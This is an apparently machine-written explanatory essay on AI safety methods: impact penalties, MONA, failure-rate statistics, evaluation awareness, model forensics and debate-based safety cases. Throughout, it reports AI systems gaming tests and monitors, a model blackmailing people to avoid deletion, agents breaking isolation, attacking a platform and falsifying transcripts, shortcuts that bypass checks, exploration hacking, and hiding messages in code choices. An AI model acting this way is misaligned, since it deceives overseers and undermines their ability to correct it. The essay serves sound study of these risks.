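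Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the scheme can't also give the expert a positive reason to reveal any other forecast about the result, such as how variable it is or how likely a particular outcome is. In the migration example, an expert would have a reason to say whether to migrate and what the migration is worth on average, but no reason to separately mention a 1-in-200 chance of losing all the booking records. The manager would also learn nothing about the rejected options. An AI system that holds shares in a measured result could gain by inflating the measurement.

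Competition between forecasters avoids some of these limits. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) addresses the same conflict of interest, in which a lone forecaster rewarded for accuracy will steer the decision maker towards predictable actions. With two or more forecasters, the decision maker can score them against each other, so that one's gain is the other's loss, and take the action with the most favourable forecast from anyone. If one forecaster understates how good the best action is, an honest rival's forecast still gets it chosen. Hudson proves that in any equilibrium the decision maker picks the best action, without randomizing. However, forecasts about the other actions never affect the score, so a forecaster loses nothing by getting them wrong. The second forecaster could be a copy of the same model, which takes few extra resources, but copies are likely to share the same mistakes.

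*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) looks for ways to elicit the simplest information that is enough for a particular decision. But payment schemes can only bring out what the forecaster already believes. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the forecaster has such beliefs, which is reasonable for a human expert with a career in wind energy. A model's beliefs come from training, so if its training contained nothing like the action in question, an honest answer may still be a poor guess.

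### Comparing the world with doing nothing

Some methods make the agent's reward depend on what would have happened if it had acted differently. An *impact penalty* lowers the reward when the agent changes the world relative to an *inaction baseline*, the imagined world in which it did nothing.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures impact by what the agent can no longer reach. Let R(s, x) be 1 if the agent is already in state x, and let it shrink by a factor of 0.9, say, for every step that the agent needs to get from s to x. If s is the state after the action and b is the baseline state, the penalty is the average over all states x of

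max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x)).

This example uses a single state x, in which the booking database is intact. Doing nothing leaves it intact, so R(b, x) is 1. If the agent makes a change that it can undo in one step, R(s, x) is 0.9 and the loss is 0.1. If repairs take 20 steps, R(s, x) is about 0.12 and the loss is 0.88. If no repair is possible, the loss is 1. The penalty therefore rises gradually as actions become harder to reverse.

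*Attainable utility preservation*, a related method from Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses a set of extra goals instead of states. For each goal i, it compares the reward the agent could still earn after action a with what it could earn after doing nothing, ∅:

|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

This method penalizes an agent for deleting the database, because the agent then becomes worse at any goal that needs the data. It also penalizes an agent for giving itself administrator rights, because the agent then becomes better at many goals.

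The choice of baseline greatly affects the penalty. Comparing the world with how it was at the start would penalize the agent for every booking customers had made since then. The "stepwise" version compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. After the agent deletes a database, the baseline for later steps has no database either, so the agent is penalized for the deletion only once. But doing nothing can itself be harmful. If a driver does nothing, the car leaves the road, and if an agent that runs a firm's nightly backups does nothing, no backup is made. The penalty leaves out any damage that inaction would also have caused. The 2018 paper suggests a baseline such as following the road, but notes that this is hard to define for tasks in general.

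The researchers used a simulator to compute the baseline, and computed reachability between all pairs of states. For an agent in a real company, the baseline has to be a prediction, perhaps from a learned simulator. The agent could also learn the values Q_i from experience, by acting in some situations and holding back in similar ones. This should work for actions it has taken many times, but a developer wants the penalty mainly for actions that the agent must never try. The developer could also label the dangerous actions by hand, though Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests show how easily such labels go wrong.

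### Rewarding judgment instead of outcomes

A supervisor can also judge an action without waiting to see its outcome. The judgment serves as the reward, so the trainer doesn't need to see the outcome of any action, taken or untaken. But the agent might learn to tamper with the judgment, for instance by editing the file that stores the supervisor's ratings.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato et al., 2020) describes a way to train an agent without rewarding it for tampering with its ratings. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, a, and asks the supervisor about the other, b. Suppose that a tampers with the ratings by adding c(a) to whatever the supervisor says. If the supervisor's real approval of b is A(b), the agent receives A(b) + c(a). Because the two draws are independent, c(a) is the same on average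 for every b. Like a baseline, it therefore doesn't change the average direction of training, and the tampering action gets no credit for the higher rating.

The researchers compared this agent with an otherwise identical version that asked about the action it was taking. This let them check whether it matters that the agent asks about a different action from the one it takes, or whether it is enough to train on approval one step at a time. The method needs only resampling, since the agent asks the supervisor about an action it may never take. This also means there may be no outcome to show whether the supervisor was right.

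Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar idea to longer plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with all the rewards that follow, so an agent can learn to spend its first step making the second easier to cheat on. Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking*. Their method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, trains each action only on its own reward,

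r = r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base r_A on what actually happened next. The agent can then learn a long plan, but only one whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback.

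A version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a function that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on held-out tests.

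In the loan task, the agent summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent exceeded this limit by learning to write more doubtful summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, which didn't alert a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with or without the change.

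In a small grid world monitored by a camera, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. The episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. The agent could score twice by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. Agents trained over a long enough horizon learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues made the approval depend on outcomes. A frozen model read each loan summary and made the decision, and the result of that decision became the approval for the summary. The cheating came back, because the agent learned to hint at nationality in a tone that the frozen model responded to. The method would also lose its protection if an overseer who could rewind the world tried every action, saw where it led and approved it accordingly. Farquhar and colleagues note that playing out the full trajectory in the real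 environment and rewarding the result would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Whether the approver can see far enough

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognized the tests and returned the expected answers. The PocketOS deletion also took a single command, so an approver would have had to recognize the danger from the command and whatever was known about the system.

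*MONA* shows that its method finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy. If the approval equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume that the approver knows how the world will respond on average.

In the grid world, the researchers could supply such an approver because they had solved the whole grid by computer. They then added random errors to its judgments. The one-step agent behaved as intended more consistently when the errors were small. When they were large, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, so it had to learn partly from outcomes. The experiment shows that good foresight helps, but the approver's foresight came from a complete model of the world. The approver needed much less foresight in the two language-model tasks, since a bad loan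 summary has no lasting effects when the data are invented.

Real approvers may lack a fact they need to judge an action. At PocketOS, an approver who believed that the volume belonged only to the staging environment might well have allowed the deletion. Training can make this problem worse because it reinforces whatever the approver likes. If an approver wrongly accepts one harmful plan in a hundred, and the errors are independent, an agent that tries 100 harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

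Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could use a prediction market or a research team. Either would probably have uncovered the shared volume. But they warn that traders predicting the agent's reward might also notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and predict a high reward, without revealing that the agent was cheating. The overseer would then approve the summary for the wrong reason.

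An approver can also be too cautious. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it beforehand. Occasionally missing such a move seems acceptable when a mistake would be permanent.

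In the rental firm's migration, even an excellent approver would not know whether any customer's software reads the old tables, because nobody knows. But the approver could give a higher rating to a different first step, such as blocking access to the old tables for an hour on a quiet morning. Any software that depended on them would fail during that hour, which would inconvenience a few customers, but the tables would still exist and the agent could restore access.

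## Estimating risk from repeated tests

The rental firm could also have the agent rehearse the migration on a copy of its booking system. After each run, the firm's developers would count the broken bookings and restore the copy, repeating the test as many times as they liked. Developers test most agents in roughly this way. The results apply to the real system only as far as the copy resembles it.

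*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind with 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or refunding part of an order. A language model plays the customer. Before every attempt, the test software restores the task's databases to the same contents and opens a separate session for the agent's tools. Afterwards a program checks the databases, so an agent fails if it refunds the wrong order, even if it writes a polite confirmation. The researchers warn that attempts must not share database rows, cached data or side effects, or the success rates become unreliable.

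Resets let testers treat the runs as independent draws with the same chance of success, like throws of one die.

### One success or an unbroken series

Testers summarize repeated runs in two ways. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and the stricter *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, these are 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. In practice nobody knows p, so testers run the task n times and count the successes, c. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the estimates

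pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Both formulas assume that earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones.

Suppose an agent completes the migration in 6 of 10 rehearsals. Of the 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, 4 contain only failures and 20 contain only successes. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 4/120, or 96.7%, while pass^3 is 20/120, or 16.7%.

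For an agent that gets a single attempt, k = 1, so pass@k and pass^k both equal the plain success rate, here 60%, and quoting pass@3 would be misleading. Pass@k is suitable when the user can reset the environment after each failure and recognize a success, as best-of-n selection requires. For an agent that must do the same job correctly every night, pass^k is the better measure. If such an agent succeeds 99% of the time, it has only a 74% chance of getting through 30 nights without a failure.

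Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each task. A small model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.50%, and solved 47.53% of the tasks in all 20 attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, the probability of 20 successes in a row would have been 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks. On the tasks it did not solve every time, its success rate averaged about 36%. A company that knew which tasks the agent solved reliably could assign it only those, though 20 successes are weak evidence of reliability if one failure would be permanent.

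### A thousand clean runs

Before an irreversible action, developers want a failure rate so low that a test will probably show no failures at all. Suppose the agent takes the risky action once in each of 1,000 independent runs, and nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)^1000. It drops to 5% when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If a system completes 1,000 independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate per run is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such test series would contain a failure. For n failure-free runs, the bound is roughly 3/n.

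At a failure rate of 0.3%, an agent that took the action a million times would fail about 3,000 times. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the clean test can't distinguish these cases. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. If each run takes five minutes, that is more than 28 years of machine time, or about ten days on a thousand machines.

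The runs must also cover the right variety of situations. Suppose the agent always fails on an unusual database layout, which 1% of rental firms have, and two testers each do 1,000 runs. The first copies the systems of ten randomly chosen firms and runs the agent 100 times in each copy, which leaves a 90% chance of missing the problem. The second copies the systems of 1,000 randomly chosen firms, runs the agent once in each, and will almost certainly find it. With resets, the first test takes much less work than the second because the tester only has to build ten environments.

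### Forecasting failures that the test never shows

A test with no failures still contains information about risk, because some runs may have come closer to failing than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to estimate risks at a scale much larger than the test. For each query, they measure the *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that a new answer shows the unwanted behaviour. One query may produce a dangerous answer once in a thousand samples and another once in a billion, although a single answer to each would probably look fine.

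The estimate then uses only the worst queries. Suppose a test has 1,000 queries. The tenth-worst has probability p = 10⁻⁴ of getting a dangerous answer and represents the worst query in a hundred, while the worst has p = 10⁻³ and represents the worst in a thousand. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of ¾. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, it will be 2.25 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.69 for the worst in 100,000, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.02. A deployment with 100,000 queries would then be likely to include one that gets a dangerous answer about once in 50 tries.

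The method assumes that −log(−log p) for the worst of n queries rises linearly with log n. Results about the extremes of random samples make this plausible for many distributions. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

The method was tested on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful but wide, since a forecast of one in a thousand could mean a true value of one in a hundred. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that modelled all the queries instead of the worst ones. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they give developers false confidence.

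In another experiment, models with many different standing instructions answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The researchers caution that a model may choose differently in a quiz than in open-ended work.

Resampling an agent's next command is enough to measure p only if the danger is in that command. If the agent reaches the danger after a dozen harmless steps, each sample is a full rollout and needs its own reset.

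The forecast also fails if the trend stops being linear beyond the data, and ten points don't determine a line very precisely. Jones and colleagues could check the forecast only for deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test. They also assume that the queries in the test and in deployment come from the same distribution, so the forecast doesn't account for attackers who adapt to the model or customers who find new uses for it.

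### Testing on real conversations

One way to make a test resemble deployment is to build it from an earlier deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut them off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. They did this for several releases, with about 1.3 million conversations in total, and compared the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour in these responses with the rates after release. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

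Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate than the naive forecast that nothing would change from the previous model. Developers most need to know about large changes, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

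They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live one. Changes in what people asked mattered less. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This suggests that even for a chatbot, restoring the conversation doesn't always restore the environment, because some answers depend on tools whose state the conversation doesn't record.

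The problem is worse for agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change outside systems. Williams and colleagues point out that recreating the exact state of those systems may be infeasible, and that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. For coding agents, they had another language model imitate the tools.

The method also cannot reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million conversations.

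### Tests that a model can recognize

Real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's work to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of records from standard tests as tests, depending on the test. It gave the same label to 5.38% of real traffic and 5.12% of the simulated traffic. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

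Other developers' models can also recognize tests. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average probability above 83% that transcripts from some of the benchmarks were tests. The open models in the study also performed well above chance.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. In 26.8% of runs testing for *scheming* (covertly pursuing goals the developer doesn't share), GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test. These figures probably understate how often models recognize tests, since a model may do so without writing it down.

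The risk estimate depends on how much a model's behaviour on the same task differs between when it recognizes a test and when it sees what looks like ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* is named after this difference. The paper gives an example from OpenAI, in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may come from models recognizing the test.

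In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99% of them. Only about ten of 1,000 clean runs are then evidence about deployment, and ten clean runs leave an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate. Adding more recognizable tests would do little to lower this bound, though nobody has shown that current models are this bad.

Better copies can remove some of the clues that a model is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes clues in the environment from clues in the task itself. A tester can fill an empty inbox with realistic mail, but a well-informed model still has good reason to suspect a test if nobody would yet give the task to an AI system in real life. This may be unavoidable for the most dangerous actions, since a responsible company would allow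 them only in a copy.

### Runs that affect each other

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking ability, intending to keep them fully isolated from one another. METR, an independent evaluation group, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

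The 700 attackers do not count as 700 independent failures, since many joined a project that others had started. Communication can also make a clean result misleading. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of discovering a way to cheat on its own, and any agent that does immediately tells the rest of its batch, who then all cheat. In a batch of 1,000 agents, there is a 61% chance that none discovers the method. A tester who sees such a batch and assumes independence will report an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. But in the other 39% of batches every agent cheats, so the average failure rate is 39%.

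Better isolation would make the runs independent again, but it would also hide how agents behave together. METR found that the agents reached goals together that none could have reached alone, and that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. If a company's deployed agents will be able to reach each other, testing them one at a time will miss this behaviour. The tester has to run whole groups, reset everything the group can touch between runs, and count each group as one draw.

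### Investigating one suspicious act

Repeated runs can also help after something has gone wrong. The PocketOS agent wrote a confession, but a model's account of its motives is only another output and may be wrong. An investigator can instead sample the next command many times from the saved transcript, starting just before the deletion, and count how often the model issues a delete command. The investigator can then change one detail, such as the instructions or the location of the token, and count again. If the rate drops sharply, that detail probably contributed to the deletion.

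*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of work *model forensics* and argues that companies will need it before deciding how to respond to an alarming act. A rule requiring approval may be enough for a model that deleted monitoring code by mistake, but a model that did it to escape oversight would look for a way around the rule. The essay lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have harmless explanations. In one, people were about to delete Claude Opus 4.1, and it blackmailed them in 86% of runs. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction telling the model to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals.

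The essay also describes an investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that sometimes took shortcuts. Its task was to add an automatic check to a software library and save the change, but many existing errors in the library made the check fail. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. As the researchers reduced the number of errors, the shortcuts became steadily less common, as one would expect if the model was avoiding work. When they let the model choose how widely a reviewer would examine its changes, it never chose a narrower review to hide a shortcut. They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, and they warned that the model might have recognized the test or misunderstood the choice. *Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the essay, applies the same approach in six environments.

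This investigation changed the files that the agent worked on, so every variation needed a reset. Investigators who vary only the model's reasoning can work from text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examined four models in a blackmail scenario. For each model, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that had led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations from each sentence. When a sentence is deleted, the model often makes the same point later, so they also compared continuations in which the idea never came back. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while sentences in which it formed a plan had more.

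Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the process with an AI investigator that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and draws 30 new answers for each edit. They also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity could help predict the results without new samples. An AI predictor with these tools did no better than one that only read the transcript, which is a good reason to run the experiment when possible.

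Thirty samples are enough to detect large effects on common behaviour. If the act recurs in 15 of 30 samples, its true rate is probably between about a third and two-thirds. But if the agent would delete the database only once in 1,000 tries, there is a 97% chance that 30 samples contain no deletion. The investigator might then wrongly conclude that the transcript was incomplete, or that the edit being tested had fixed the problem.

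The edits can also distort the result. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences inserted into a model's reasoning had little effect, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had a much larger one. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that someone has altered their earlier output. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the inserted passages that argued against its usual preferences as not its own, depending on how the researchers had inserted them, and it never disowned a passage it had written. It often returned to its usual view without mentioning the change. In some longer transcripts, the model cited as a clue hidden formatting tags that the software had left in the messages.

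UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists how to amplify one ambiguous warning sign through variations as an open research question. It also raises the problem of telling when a variation is so extreme that it would push any model into bad behaviour. For example, an investigator who keeps editing the PocketOS transcript until the agent deletes something learns little about why it did so in the original incident.

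### What a transcript cannot restore

An investigator needs the agent's state from the moment before a decision to reproduce that decision. The visible transcript may leave out stored memory, hidden instructions or part of the model's reasoning, and the developer may have replaced the model since. Agents may also have falsified the transcript, as METR found they had done in small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the July incident.

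Following the agent beyond its next decision also requires the world state. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the message history and file system snapshots as the minimum, but says these may not allow a full replay if the agent used live outside services. With the PocketOS transcript alone, an investigator could count how often the model proposes to look for another access token after its credentials fail. To measure how often this search ends in a deletion, the investigator would also need the staging environment, the unrelated file that held the token, and a stand-in for Railway with a disposable volume.

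## Correcting a system after it has erred

Finding out why the PocketOS agent deleted the database may prevent another deletion, though it doesn't undo the rental firms' disrupted weekend. Developers correct many systems this way. They let a model act, look for its mistakes and train it on them, as Cursor does with its coding agent about every five hours. This *online training* never returns the world to an earlier state, so the mistakes made between updates have to do little enough harm to be acceptable.

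### What counts as low stakes

Paul Christiano made that condition precise in 2021. He defined a situation as *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This rules out settings where AI systems could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, because retraining would come too late.

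Suppose the system makes T decisions in a row. Let U_t(y) be the total value people can expect if the system gives output y at decision t and then behaves as an aligned model would, doing what people want at every later decision. The definition needs two more quantities:

- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that any one decision can matter. For any two outputs y and y′, U_t(y) and U_t(y′) differ by at most ρ.
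- k is the *latency*. The developer can train the system on everything up to decision t in time for decision t + k.

The goal is a total value that falls short of an aligned model's by no more than

O(ρk√T),

where O means "at most some constant times". The product ρk is the most damage the system can do before retraining catches up with it. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision falls towards zero.

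If the constant is 1, ρ is $100 and k is 1,000, the bound after a million decisions is $100 million, or $100 per decision. That guarantees nothing, because no decision could lose more than $100. After a hundred million decisions, the bound is $1 billion, or $10 per decision. In general, the bound improves on the obvious limit of ρT only when T is larger than k².

Latency is measured in decisions rather than hours, so a busy system can have a very high k. Cursor's autocomplete model handles 400 million requests a day. If a model with that much traffic were updated every five hours, it would make about 83 million decisions between updates.

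Suppose that one of the decisions could cost a billion dollars. Then ρ is a billion dollars, however trivial the other decisions are, and the bound after a hundred million decisions is $10 quadrillion. The bound still holds, but it is too large to be useful. Because U_t includes everything that follows a decision, it counts permanent damage, so an action that leads into a trap makes ρ huge. Measuring regret from wherever the agent ends up leaves that damage out.

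### Why retraining copes with new situations

Models often behave badly on inputs unlike those they were trained on. Christiano argues that when the stakes are low, developers don't need to anticipate such inputs. Suppose an agent handles refunds for a rental firm, and a storm leads to many claims unlike any in its training. It will get some of them wrong, the developers will train it on those cases, and it will improve. If a bad refund costs at most $100, the firm can afford the mistakes the agent makes before it improves.

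The definition of U_t turns this into an argument about sums. Let y_t be the system's actual output at decision t, and y*_t the output an aligned model would have given. U_t already assumes good behaviour from the next decision onward, so

U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t).

The total shortfall therefore splits into losses from single decisions:

regret = sum over t of [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)].

Each term compares two outputs in a situation that actually arose, so training on those situations covers exactly the cases the terms measure. If the inputs change, some terms grow for a while and then shrink.

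*Gradient descent*, the usual training method, adjusts the weights a little after each batch of examples. It provably meets the bound if the error it reduces is *convex*, which roughly means shaped like a single valley. A neural network's error is not convex, but Christiano expects a similar bound to hold relative to the best model that training could find. He offers a plausible argument for this rather than a proof.

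In practice, the developer also has to train on someone's estimate of these values. Nobody can observe U_t(y*_t), since the system didn't give that output, and even the value of the output it did give may depend on facts that emerge years later. Christiano chose the low-stakes case partly to isolate this problem of finding a good training objective, which researchers call *outer alignment*.

He also warns that low-stakes settings can go very badly. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, those steps can still make things steadily worse. Retraining corrects only errors that somebody recognizes. If the refund agent slowly shifts costs onto customers in ways its reviewers find reasonable, retraining will strengthen that behavior.

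### A safety case built on a reset

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies Christiano's definition to an AI company that uses its own model for research. One copy of the model advises the developers but can't run code. Another works as an agent in a datacentre with no outside connection.

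UK AISI describes the routine in a forum version of the sketch. Developers send the agent a research question, and it works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, with free use of the datacentre. In that time it does work that would take people one to two weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre.

The company trains the agent through prover-estimator debate and keeps training it during use, evaluating every action by debate and updating the weights every k steps. To check the paper more strictly, the company trains another version of the model as a checker, has it debate the paper n times, and uses the paper only if it passes every time.

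The argument that this is safe has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well, so that neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. The game rewards correct answers, so a model that plays it well is wrong in only a small share of cases, ε′.
3. Because training continues during use, the share of errors stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

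The sketch describes a major gap in the first claim. A model could hold back strategies that training would reward, so that training never reinforces them, which is called *exploration hacking*. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. One proposed test is to freeze one debater, Alice, and train her opponent further. If Alice's reward barely falls, her play was probably close to the best available.

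UK AISI says it doesn't yet know how to rule out exploration hacking. A commenter on its post objected that a complete solution would have to make a model reveal any secret that people could check, even an arbitrary password. That might be nearly as hard as alignment.

In prover-estimator debate, a debater may be able to use a term in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense elsewhere. Cross-examination would catch this by questioning an earlier copy of the debater, and UK AISI hopes a later protocol can combine cross-examination with prover-estimator debate.

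### How many errors it takes

The fourth claim depends on Z, the smallest number of individually bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. UK AISI can't tell which errors the debates will miss or what those errors would do, so it assumes that each one does as much harm as possible. The sketch works through only one danger, sabotaged research, where a bad action might be faking data, setting up a misleading experiment or leaving a bug in the code. Escaping from the datacentre and smuggling out malicious code would need separate arguments.

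Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and gets one in a thousand wrong, so it makes 10 errors per run on average. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions and the errors are independent, the chance of 50 in one run is less than one in a billion billion. But ten runs produce about 100 errors, which is enough for sabotage if the later runs can build on the earlier ones.

The reset is meant to keep the runs separate. It removes any file the agent planted or altered, so the agent has to start its sabotage over in each run.

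However, the errors may not be independent. UK AISI's research agenda notes that learning theory usually treats errors as random, but in the worst case an advanced model could choose where to make them. An agent could make no errors in nine runs and 100 in the tenth, and its average would still be one in a thousand. Frequent retraining within a run should make it harder to concentrate errors in one run, but only if the debates detect them.

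The sketch lists several *defeaters*, possible facts that would break the argument:

- Continued training could make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions.
- The agent could sabotage research slowly, with statements that are misleading but true.
- The company might not follow its own procedure. UK AISI suggests regular checks by outsiders.
- The agent might interfere with the reset. Copies in different runs might also act in concert without communicating, because they are the same model and would reason alike.

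Isolation has looked harder since OpenAI's hacking test of July 2026, in which supposedly separate agents found a way to communicate.

Even a perfect reset restores only the datacentre. By then the developers have read the paper, and if they include part of it in the next question, information passes from one run to the next. The updated weights also carry information between runs, since online training is useful only if the agent keeps what it has learned. The third claim requires some information to carry over, but the fourth requires as little as possible.

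Replying to another commenter, one of the researchers behind UK AISI's sketch agreed that the fourth claim was its weakest part. They had treated it as a stop-gap while they worked on the rest, and thought they had said too little about the chance that the set-up would fail, for instance because the agent persuaded people to relax it or tampered with the training inside the datacentre. The sketch concludes that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

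*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify a system after building it, whereas older safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, because one of its four claims concerns training during use. The sketch contains much less about what the company should do after sabotage succeeds.

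### When one error is enough

If a single action can cause a catastrophe, Z is 1 and the fourth claim fails by definition. The third fails too, because the company can't wait for the catastrophe and then train on it.

A lower latency doesn't solve this. Debate training leaves some errors even when it works, so UK AISI adds a term to Christiano's bound:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The new term grows in proportion to T, so the average loss no longer falls to zero. If ρ is $100 and ε′ is one in a thousand, the agent keeps losing up to 10 cents per decision, which a company might accept. Raising ρ to $1 billion raises that limit to $1 million per decision.

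UK AISI's main idea for high-stakes use is to correct the system before it acts. The agent would propose many candidate actions, and the company would apply something like online training to them. Generating many candidates would reduce the regret further. The research agenda mentions a related approach, averaging over many outputs so that no single response takes effect.

Suppose the agent writes five plans, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of being harmful, and acts only on a plan that at least three of the five support. The chance that three or more are harmful is about one in 100 million. But all five come from one model, so if the model wrongly believes that a volume belongs only to the staging environment, all five plans may delete it. UK AISI expects filtering to help maintain the error rate, but says it would only partly repair the claim that the remaining errors are harmless.

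Another hope is that the worst errors are also the easiest for human judges to notice, so the ones they miss would mostly be minor. This seems plausible for accidents, but less so for a model that selects errors because the judges will miss them.

### Harm without any errors

Repeated use of a misaligned model could be unsafe even if the model never made an error, because many tasks have more than one correct answer and the model could choose among them to suit its own goals. *Unexploitable search* calls this the *exploitable search problem*.

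If a program leaves open 30 small two-way choices, such as which of two functions comes first, it has more than a billion correct versions, and a model could use those choices to hide a 30-bit message. It could also choose designs that will be easier to attack later. UK AISI lists both dangers. A reviewer who checks each program for mistakes will find none, so retraining has nothing to correct. A hidden message that reaches a later run also carries information past the reset.

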